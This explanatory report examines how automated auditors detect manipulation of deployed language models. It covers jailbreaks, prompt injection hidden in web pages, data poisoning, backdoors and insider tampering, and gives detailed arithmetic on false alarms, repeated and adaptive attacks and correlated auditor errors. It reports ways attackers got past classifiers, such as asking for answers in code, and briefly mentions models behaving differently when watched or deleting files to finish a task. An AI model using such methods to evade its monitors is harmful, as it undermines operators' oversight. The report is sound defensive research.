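# How reliably AI auditing tools detect manipulation of deployed models, and what new failures they add

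## What counts as manipulation of a deployed model, and what an AI auditor does

Companies now use language models to answer customers, search internal documents, write code and operate other software. Some people try to make these models act against the company's intentions. They may type hostile requests into the chat window, leave instructions in a web page that the model will read later, or tamper with the data and files it relies on. A busy system produces far more text than staff could read, so companies increasingly use other AI systems to watch for such interference.

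Manipulation is a deliberate act by someone without authority that makes a deployed model behave in a way its operator (the company or agency that runs it) did not intend. An AI auditor is an automated, AI-based system that examines a deployed model for signs of manipulation. Anyone considering installing one has to ask how much manipulation it would catch and what new failures it would add.

### The deployed model as a system

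A deployed model is an AI model in live use, together with the instructions, data sources and tools that its operator has connected to it. The model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns input into output. Ordinary software surrounds the weights. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. Retrieval software looks up documents and adds passages from them to the prompt, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Memory carries notes from one session to the next. Tools let the model take actions such as searching a mailbox or making a payment. Serving software loads the weights onto a machine and runs them.

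Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, follow one request through an LLM-enabled application in eight stages. The user sends a prompt. A coordinating program, the client, checks which tools are available and passes a combined prompt to the model, which may consult databases or memory. The model returns a draft and a plan for using tools. The client then runs the tools, builds a final prompt from the results, gets the final answer from the model and delivers it to the user. Some of these steps can repeat many times within one task. This design creates a security risk because the operator's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page can all reach the model as text in the same prompt, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the page as information rather than as instructions.

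### Where someone can interfere

The user's prompt is the most exposed point because attacking it takes no special access. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety rules forbid. In a hypothetical example from Zhang and colleagues, someone orders a financial assistant to ignore its privacy rules and print recent credit card numbers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes this kind of attacker as someone who can send prompts and observe outputs, and who may know the model's family but not its weights or hidden instructions.

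In prompt injection, someone places instructions in text that the model reads as part of its job, such as an e-mail or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. Zhang and colleagues imagine a product-review page with a hidden instruction for an agent to pay a tip that the user has supposedly approved. (An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps.) Many authors use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include hostile instructions from the user, and call the web-page case "indirect". The narrower usage is helpful because it separates jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, from cases like the web page, in which the user is usually the victim.

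Planted text need not contain instructions. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who puts poisoned content in the internal documentation that a support portal uses to answer employees' questions. If that content is just a false procedure, an auditor that looks for commands will find nothing.

An attacker can also act earlier, through data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. For instance, an attacker might publish web pages that a developer later collects for training, so that the model gives wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears. Hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger is present is called a backdoor. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) cites a finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of documents an attacker needs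 stays nearly constant regardless of the size of the model or its clean training set. If that holds generally, larger models are no better protected, because the attacker needs few if any extra documents while the amount of data open to tampering grows.

Fine-tuning adapts a model to a particular job through a further, shorter round of training, often on data from business partners. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an aerospace company fine-tunes a model on maintenance logs from several vendors, and the model then plays down alerts about overheating turbines.

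The two remaining points, the settings and the serving machine, are inside the operator's own premises. The settings are the simpler of the two. An employee with access to the configuration could add a line to the system prompt telling a purchasing assistant to favour one supplier, without changing the weights. On the serving machine, an intruder could replace the weights file with an altered copy or change the software that runs it. Zhang and colleagues also list the channel that delivers model updates and the repository that stores the models among the places to watch.

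An outsider can try a jailbreak or a prompt injection at any time, and can poison data that a developer collects without checking. Changing settings or files takes an insider, or an outsider who has already broken in. The type of attack affects what an auditor has to look at. Jailbreaks and prompt injections pass through the running system as text. A poisoned model may produce ordinary text until the trigger arrives, so *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* describes poisoning as persistent and hard to detect with run-time defences.

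### Error, drift and misbehaviour that nobody induced

Suppose an AI office assistant deletes a project folder. It may have followed an instruction in an email, which is manipulation, or misread the user's request, which is ordinary error. The cause may also be drift, which means that the inputs or surroundings have gradually moved away from the conditions under which the operator tested the system. For example, the company may have changed how it names folders since the assistant went live, so that a clean-up routine that used to work now deletes the wrong ones. Or the assistant may have deleted the folder because that was the quickest way to make its task count as finished, although nobody asked it to or tricked it into doing so.

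US government bodies make much the same distinctions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took public comments on the security of AI agents until March 2026. Its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* separates risks from hostile data, risks from insecure models (such as poisoned ones) and harmful actions that a model takes without hostile input. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published practices for incidents in which an AI agent departs from its mandate. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that these practices cover only "uninstructed" actions, and that actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model count as instructed.

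That exclusion is worth keeping for measurement, though a security-company executive, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls it a blind spot. He has a point for a company whose systems an agent has damaged, because the damage is the same whatever the cause.

Monitoring tools have difficulty making this distinction, though. All four versions of the deleted folder leave the same log entry, so nobody knows at the moment of the alert which one occurred. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that conventional network, device and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. An operator therefore needs new records for all of these, and one shared set is cheaper to build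 than several. Zhang and colleagues list drift and misinformation alongside prompt injection and poisoning among their fourteen threat categories. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that handles customers' security incidents, advises operators to write down beforehand what drift looks like in their system and where an intrusion could hide behind "normal" behaviour.

The same tools can look for both mistakes and manipulation, but a good score at catching mistakes is weak evidence about manipulation until someone tests the tool on both. An attacker can study the auditor's reactions and change the attack, which doesn't happen with accidental errors such as misread requests. Drift shows up in averages over weeks, whereas a prompt injection may sit in one e-mail out of a million. A collection of everyday failures, however large, will almost certainly lack the trigger for a backdoor.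 A model that pursues its own aim may hide its steps, but one following a planted instruction may act openly, so a reviewer tuned to detect secrecy could miss it.

### What NIST found about monitoring

The broadest official survey of monitoring for deployed AI systems is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in March 2026. It defines post-deployment as the period after an AI system enters at least partial working operation, and monitoring as any measurement in that period, continuous or not, of the system and the components that interact with it directly. Under these definitions, auditing is a fairly narrow kind of monitoring.

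Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality (does the system still work as intended?);
- operations (is the service consistent across its infrastructure?);
- human factors (is the system transparent to people, and of high quality?);
- security (is it secure against attacks and misuse?);
- compliance (does it follow the relevant laws and rules?);
- large-scale impacts (does it promote human flourishing?).

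The study drew on 87 papers released up to June 2025 and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The study describes what practitioners worry about but does not test any detectors, and the field has changed since the summer of 2025.

The short security section lists only one barrier specific to security, the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour, meaning that a system acts differently when it is observed. (The web summary, NIST's *New Report*, calls this a "gap", a term Rao and colleagues reserve for neglected topics.) In the terms set out above, such deception is mostly misbehaviour that nobody induced. The section lists no barrier specific to detecting an outsider's prompt injection or an insider's change of settings. Even the formal definition of security monitoring, measuring where a system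 is "potentially vulnerable", fits searching for weak points better than detecting an attack in progress.

This silence is weak evidence that practitioners find manipulation easy to detect. NIST covers attacks in a separate taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which may partly explain the silence. Rao and colleagues also moved many security complaints into a chapter on problems common to all six categories. In that chapter, attendees report a lack of standards that work across providers and ask whether anyone has assessed the monitoring products on the market. One attendee did not know where to report odd model behaviour, as opposed to a conventional software flaw. The chapter also cites a warning that organisations may lack the expertise to recognise an attack on their AI.

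### The five stages of an auditor

An auditor works in five stages, and remarks from the NIST workshops show that practitioners are unsure about each one. An assistant that reads an employee's mail might, for example, receive a message with a hidden instruction to forward invoices to a stranger.

An auditor might receive the message alone, the assistant's answer, or the full record of tools used. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording the format of every tool's reply, since a sentence in a field that should hold only "true" or "false" is suspicious. They also suggest keeping each retrieved passage's source, date and a digital fingerprint that exposes later changes. Attendees at the workshops had trouble with logging when the parts of a system run in many places, and an auditor cannot judge records it doesn't receive.

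The second stage turns the observation into a score. The score could measure how strongly text that is supposed to be data resembles an instruction, or how much a prompt differs from typical prompts. A second language model can also assess the material, and attendees asked how such a "model as a judge" should be combined with human reviewers. The third stage applies a threshold, the score at which the auditor raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more manipulation but also flags more harmless traffic. Attendees called for "deviation thresholds", though for performance rather than attacks.

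The alert must then go to a program, a security team, another AI system or perhaps the model's vendor. One attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Finally, the operator's software can respond by deleting the message, asking the employee to confirm the forwarding, withdrawing the assistant's access to the mailbox or just logging the event. Another attendee found it unclear what the plan was after an anomaly had been detected. Choosing a response is harder with an agent than with an infected computer because, as ExecutiveGov reports from the 2026 workshop, an agent may reach many connected services and isolating one machine may not stop it.

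A detection rate is the share of real manipulations that an auditor flags. It measures only the first three stages, so an auditor can flag every attack and still protect nobody if no one reads its alerts.

The tools on offer fill different stages, and none of them covers all five on its own.

| Tool | What it observes | How it scores | Threshold, recipient and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: a model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless | A prompt, a retrieved text or an answer | A number for each text | The operator sets the threshold; software can block at once |
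| Probe: a small classifier that reads internal activations | The numbers a model computes while it processes text | A number, as with a classifier | As with a classifier, but the operator needs access to the model's internals |
| Transcript reviewer: a language model that reads the record of a task | Messages, tool calls and results over a whole task | A verdict or rating, often with reasons | Can itself be the recipient of alerts from a cheaper tool; a person or program responds |
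| Auditing agent: a language model with tools that investigates over many steps | Whatever its tools let it open or test in a model or dataset | A written finding | A person usually has to read the finding and decide |
| Integrity check: a test that the model, settings and software are the approved ones | Files, configuration, the running machine | Match or mismatch with a reference | An exact comparison needs no tuned threshold; software can refuse to start the model |

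An integrity check doesn't need to use AI, but it belongs in the auditor because the other tools may miss an altered model that is currently behaving well.

Each stage also adds a failure that could not happen without an auditor. The operator has to collect conversations to observe them, and Rao and colleagues list among their barriers that monitoring may itself infringe security and privacy. A language model that scores hostile text may follow instructions in that text. A badly set threshold locks out honest customers. Staff who receive alerts may come to treat the absence of an alert as proof of safety. If the auditor breaks, it either fails open and lets traffic pass unchecked, or fails closed and stops all traffic, which takes the whole service down. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October 2026 practices for agents in training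 and testing ask operators to plan for this with shutdown policies that cover outages of the monitors and tampering with them.

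## How to read a detection rate: false alarms, rare attacks and repeated attempts

Suppose a company installs an auditor that flags 95% of manipulations. How useful it is depends on how often it also flags harmless traffic, how rare manipulation is and how many tries an attacker gets. Much of this is simple arithmetic, but the rest depends on how the testers measured the 95%.

### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

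The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the auditor flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are in fact manipulations. Write d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate. Of all the cases that pass through the system, a fraction d·b are manipulations that the auditor flags, and a fraction f·(1 − b) are harmless cases that it flags anyway. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

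d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are manipulative, so b is 1 in 100,000. With a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the auditor raises 95 true alerts a day and about 10,000 false ones. Under 1% of the alerts are real, so staff would have to open more than a hundred, on average, to find one attack.

Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. An auditor that caught all 100 attacks would add five true alerts a day, and that share would still be about 1%. Halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, roughly the base rate of attacks.

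*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that software that searches computer logs for break-ins will raise mostly false alarms unless its false-alarm rate is very low. Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each of which left traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson admitted that his inputs were guesses, but the conclusion holds whenever attacks are rare. He believed that if most alarms were false, the security officer would learn to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate.

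He also pointed out that when attacks are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, even if the detector is bad. In the example above, an auditor that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% of exchanges correctly, so a claim of "99.9% accuracy" is no evidence that an auditor can detect attacks.

Some recent evaluations of AI tools include this calculation. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of agents that overstep their instructions. The judge caught 95.4% of the bad cases with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, and 60% of its alerts were real. But 8.1% of the test cases were bad, which *StepShield* treats as a realistic base rate. In a service where one case in 1,000 is bad, under 2% of the same judge's alerts would be real. *HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluated AI tools for detecting invented citations, found that at a base rate of 2%, about 24 of every 25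 flags from one model were false. The base rate doesn't change how tools rank by their share of real alerts, because that ranking depends only on d/f. A buyer can therefore compare two auditors on this measure without knowing how often attacks occur, but needs that rate to estimate how many false alerts staff will face for each real one.

The usual remedy is a second stage. The company could pass all 10,095 alerts to a slower and more careful auditor, such as a transcript reviewer, that detects 90% of manipulations and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the errors of the two stages are independent, about 86 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. The more expensive tool has to check only 0.1% of the traffic, but the number of missed attacks rises from 5 a day to between 14 and 15.

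### False-alarm rates that change with the traffic

An operator normally sets the threshold by running the auditor on a sample of harmless text and choosing the score that only a small share, say 5%, exceeds. The false-alarm rate will stay at that level in use only if live traffic resembles the sample. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for 5% false alarms on a curated collection of instructions and tried them on prompts from real chatbot users. One detector's false-alarm rate rose to between 12% and 27%, depending on the model it monitored.

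Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a particular threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues report a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on a family of jailbreaks that caught only 11% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, but all of them at 7.6%. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but at the 5.4% rate most of them still fell below the threshold.

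Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high for the imaginary service, since it would produce 500,000 false alerts a day. The figure to ask for is the detection rate at a stated, low false-alarm rate, measured on traffic like the operator's own and separately for each kind of attack.

An auditor can stop a much larger share of harmless tasks than the share of harmless replies it flags. An agent may read twenty tool replies during one task. If the auditor halts the task whenever it flags a reply, a 1% false-alarm rate per reply stops 18% of harmless tasks. Liu (2026) found in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that one detector flagged 30% of harmless replies on a set of office and banking tasks, which would have stopped 60% of the tasks.

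### Attackers who try again

The miss rate, m, is the share of manipulations that the auditor fails to flag, here 5%. An attacker who makes n independent attempts gets at least one past the auditor with probability 1 − (1 − m)^n. With m at 5%, this probability is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. With m at 1%, the attacker needs 69 and 230 attempts to reach about the same probabilities, but a script could still make that many in an afternoon. An attempt that gets past the auditor must also work on the deployed model. If only half of them do, each attempt has a 2.5% chance of success, and the attacker needs 28 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

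Attempts are independent if each has the same chance of success whatever happened to the others. Tests of prompt injection on Anthropic's Claude models give a rough idea of how far real attempts depart from this. The tests measure whether the injection worked on the model, not whether an auditor flagged it, but the arithmetic is the same. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat quotes the system card (the developer's published safety report) for Opus 4.6, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) compares two later models.

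| Model | Success at one attempt | Success within several attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% | Schneier on Security |
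| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% | Schneier on Security |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. In every row, success grows more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The likely reason is that some cases are harder to attack than others, and an attack that has failed on a hard case will probably keep failing there. For example, an auditor might always miss one kind of attack in twenty and always catch the other nineteen. Its miss rate would be 5%, but an attacker who kept resending a kind it catches would never succeed, while one who tried each kind in turn would succeed within twenty attempts.

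*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that repeated attempts on a small open-weight model were close to independent, and that resending the same prompt helped the attacker less. This is weak evidence because it rests on only two samples per prompt. The formula is best treated as a rough guide for the first dozen attempts and as too pessimistic after that, provided the attacker learns nothing between attempts.

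Any success rate for repeated attempts also needs a definition of success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), making the same requests several times seemed to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a language model graded the answers. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks.

An operator can prevent retries on the same account by closing it at the first alert. The attacker then has only a 5% chance of getting anything through on that account, because the first attempt has to pass, and needs 14 accounts for a 51% chance and 45 for 90%. How much this protects the operator depends on how hard it is to open another account. It helps a lot if the operator checks identities or signs contracts, but very little if anyone can register with a throwaway e-mail address. If the operator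 instead closes the account at the third alert, the attacker gets three attempts per account, and five accounts are enough for a better than even chance.

False alarms limit how strict such a rule can be. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest user who sends 400 messages a month has a 33% chance of losing the account that month. If the operator waits for the second stage to agree, that risk falls to 0.4%, but the overall miss rate rises to 14.5%, and an attacker with five accounts again has a better than even chance of getting at least one attack past the detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) describes the same dilemma in conventional security, where acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. The article proposes policies of waiting before responding.

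Closing accounts does little against prompt injection, because the account that triggers the alert usually belongs to the victim. The operator would have to block the website or the e-mail sender instead, and an attacker can often replace either one easily.

### Two auditors with the same blind spots

A company might run two auditors side by side and act if either one raises an alert. If each misses 5% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25%. In general, both miss with probability

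m² + r·m(1 − m),

where r is the correlation of their errors, 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the auditors always fail on the same cases. (Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each auditor's result then has a variance of m(1 − m), and r times that variance is the extra chance of missing together.) With r at 0.5, the two auditors both miss 2.6% of attacks. The second auditor has then roughly halved the misses, where an independent one would have cut them to a twentieth.

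Correlation does even more harm to the two-stage arrangement described earlier, which relied on the second stage to remove 99% of the false alerts. A security trainer who pastes an example attack into the chat may well set off both tools. If their false alarms had a correlation of only 0.1, about 3,200 false alerts a day would get through the second stage instead of 100, and the share of remaining alerts that were real would drop from nearly half to under 3%.

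In practice, r depends on how differently language models fail, and the evidence suggests they fail in rather similar ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often in their mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when the more accurate models came from different companies and had different designs. The 60% isn't a value of r, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and leaves out how often that happens.

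Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adjusted for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and still found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. If that carries over to auditing, an auditor built on a close relative of the deployed model will tend to approve behaviour it should question.

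Later studies measured r directly:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.
- *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, found an average of 0.53 between judges of the same model family and 0.34 between families.
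- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. These models come from three different companies, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Pairs of one leading commercial model and one small open-weight model had only 0.07.

If each auditor misses 5% of attacks, the formula predicts that both will miss 2.9% of them at 0.56 and 0.6% at 0.07. The mixed pair looks much better, but the small models in that study chose correctly only about two thirds of the time, against 92% for the three large ones, so a small model wouldn't have a 5% miss rate.

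None of these studies involved detecting attacks, so the value of r for two real auditors remains a guess. Some direct evidence suggests that tools built on different principles miss different attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a perplexity check, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, it caught every prompt from one jailbreak family on three of the four models, while the four detectors that read the models' internal activity caught almost none. The perplexity check would therefore make a good second auditor, but it found fewer than a fifth of all attacks on those models, too few for it to work well alone.

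Detection and false alarm rates also depend on how the operator combines the auditors' verdicts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the majority sometimes outvoted models that had the correct answer. An operator who acts on any single alert can catch attacks that only a minority of auditors detect, but also gets every auditor's false alarms.

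### What a test without misses proves

Testers usually estimate an auditor's miss rate by running it on known attacks and counting the ones it misses. If the true miss rate is m, the auditor catches all n attacks in independent trials with probability (1 − m)^n, which falls below 5% only when m is larger than about 3/n. A test with no misses in n trials therefore puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the miss rate, with 95% confidence. After 300 trials without a miss, the true miss rate could still be 1%, and at that rate an attacker who makes 69 independent attempts has an even chance of getting at least one past the auditor.

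The same limit applies to false alarms, where it is a bigger problem. To show that an auditor's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 harmless cases with no alerts. The best detector in Liu's comparison raised no alerts on 339 harmless tool replies, which rules out only rates above roughly 0.9%. It flagged 0.7% of a second set of 1,533 replies in a different format.

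All this assumes that the trials are independent draws from the attacks that matter. Test sets often contain many versions of a few ideas. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that the prompts in one published jailbreak set all made the same harmful request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end. Five hundred such prompts are a fair test of the string but provide almost no evidence about other requests, so the researchers built a new set with 850 different requests.

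### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set measures an auditor's average miss rate over attacks collected beforehand, but an adaptive attacker adjusts to the auditor's reactions, searches for an attack it misses, and then reuses that attack. Protection against such an attacker depends on how long a weak spot takes to find, and the average miss rate gives little information about that.

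Developers can also train on public test sets, which makes those sets less reliable as tests. Liu searched one detector's training data and found 1,116 complete examples from a well-known benchmark. The detector caught 95% of the injections in that benchmark and 2% of those in another, at the same false-alarm rate of 1%. Liu describes his detection rates as upper bounds because he tested only fixed attacks.

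*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks tailored to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Later evaluations have had similar results. The most useful one for auditors is *BrowseSafe++* (2026), because it tests the same detector against both fixed and adaptive attacks. The detector screened web pages before an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read them, and it blocked 94.5% of the pages containing the original injections. The testers then let an attacker revise the injection up to 64 times on each of 1,024 tasks. The attacker succeeded on 84.2% of tasks with the detector in place, compared with 93.6% without it.

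These results also show how much the attacker gained by learning. Blind retries against a detector that misses 5.5% of pages would get at least one page through in 36% of tasks after eight attempts, and some of those pages would then fail to influence the agent. After the same number of attempts, the adaptive attacker had succeeded on 60% of tasks. The detector still raised the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, which is a real benefit if each attempt carries a risk or a price but makes little difference otherwise.

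*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that several defences let through few attacks on fixed tests but up to 50% of adaptive attacks. The size of that gap is uncertain because the fixed result came from 420 cases and the adaptive one from 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable. Part of the difference may come from that selection.

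*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against a purpose-built attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to try to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The 3/n rule would put its miss rate below 0.02%, but that rule assumes independent trials, and these attacks evolved from one another. Such a filter also needs something definite to look for, such as a known password, and many manipulations contain nothing that specific.

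Adaptive tests can also exaggerate the danger, because some attackers get little feedback to learn from. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page may never find out whether an auditor removed it, while someone typing into a chat window sees every refusal. The right figure for an operator lies somewhere between the fixed and adaptive results, and it moves closer to the adaptive one as the operator allows more attempts and its responses reveal more. An attacker who can get a copy of the auditor can also rehearse in private, which closing accounts won't prevent.

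## Classifiers that screen prompts, retrieved text and answers

A classifier is fast enough to stop an attack before a user sees the answer or an agent acts on a document. Anthropic built one of the best-documented screening systems, which looks for jailbreaks that could get its Claude models to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Prompt injection is harder to screen for, and there is less evidence that classifiers can detect it.

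### From a written list to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of the content the system should block and the content it should allow. The chemical-weapons version lists purifying restricted chemicals as blocked and explaining high-school chemistry as allowed. It includes allowed content to limit wrongful refusals, since a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry would probably block most chemistry.

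Language models then produced the training examples. A model that had not been trained to refuse requests wrote questions for every category on the list, with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. Software created more examples by translating the originals, paraphrasing them and rewriting them with the techniques that known jailbreaks use to hide content, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the content whatever its wording. Another model used descriptions of known attacks to generate new ones. The researchers added a large pool of harmless text and fine-tuned language models on the whole collection.

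If a new danger appears, the developer can add a category to the list and regenerate the data. Classifiers caught more attacks when they were larger or trained on more data.

### When the system stops an answer

The 2025 system had two classifiers. The first scored the prompt before the model answered. The second scored the answer while the model was writing it, because a chat service displays words as they come and can't take back a sentence the user has read.

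After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would turn out harmful. Call that estimate s_t after token t, and the threshold θ. The software cut the answer off at the first token for which s_t exceeded θ, so an answer of T tokens got through only if

max(s_1, …, s_T) ≤ θ.

In use, the running maximum of the scores determines whether an answer is interrupted, so a single stray high score is enough to stop a harmless one. Sharma and colleagues allowed for this by gradually switching the training target from the individual scores to their running maximum.

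They tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on extra refusals. The limits were 0.5% on one set of real multi-turn conversations and 5% on two other sets of harmless prompts.

A classifier's correct score doesn't help if the software acts on it too late. In one case, the classifier flagged the answers a tester obtained, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag, so the tester appeared to have beaten the system completely.

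### What the 2025 tests covered

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. Nine reports showed that much detail on more than six questions, and none showed an unprotected model's full detail on more than five.

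The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for commercial use. Sharma and colleagues then built a second version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it stopped 95% of attacks of types absent from its training data, against 14% for the model alone. But the human testers spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype and never tested this version with the low refusal rate.

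A smaller experiment gives some idea of how much each safeguard contributed. The researchers replayed a sample of the testers' prompts, and 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Some of the remaining successes are doubtful, because many testers had found that a very long answer, or an answer to a less harmful version of the question, could get enough points from the automatic grader to count as a success without containing much dangerous information.

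### Judging an answer together with its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks on the older design, whose weak point was that it read the prompt and the answer separately. If the prompt tells the model to answer in code, the answer looks innocent to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt. A prompt can also look innocent until the model starts to put its answer together. These disguises make the model less competent. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one of these attacks and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's competence even less.

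The replacement is an exchange classifier, which scores the answer as it is generated, in the context of the prompt. It halved the rate of serious breaches but used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to process every answer.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, a two-stage arrangement in which only suspicious exchanges reach the more expensive classifier. An alarm from the first stage leads to a second look and not to a refusal, so its threshold can be low. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which reuses numbers that the deployed model has computed anyway and costs almost nothing. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges the software combines the raw scores of both stages:

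z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

When the two stages' suspicion scores are combined in a weighted sum, a high score from one can outweigh a low score from the other. But an attack that doesn't raise the probe's score never reaches the second stage.

The four designs compare as follows. A breach here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with those answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

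| Design | Breaches in red-team queries | Breaches per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair: prompt and answer scored separately | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version: probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

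Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final version. They found one breach, which took 30 hours to find, and nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions.

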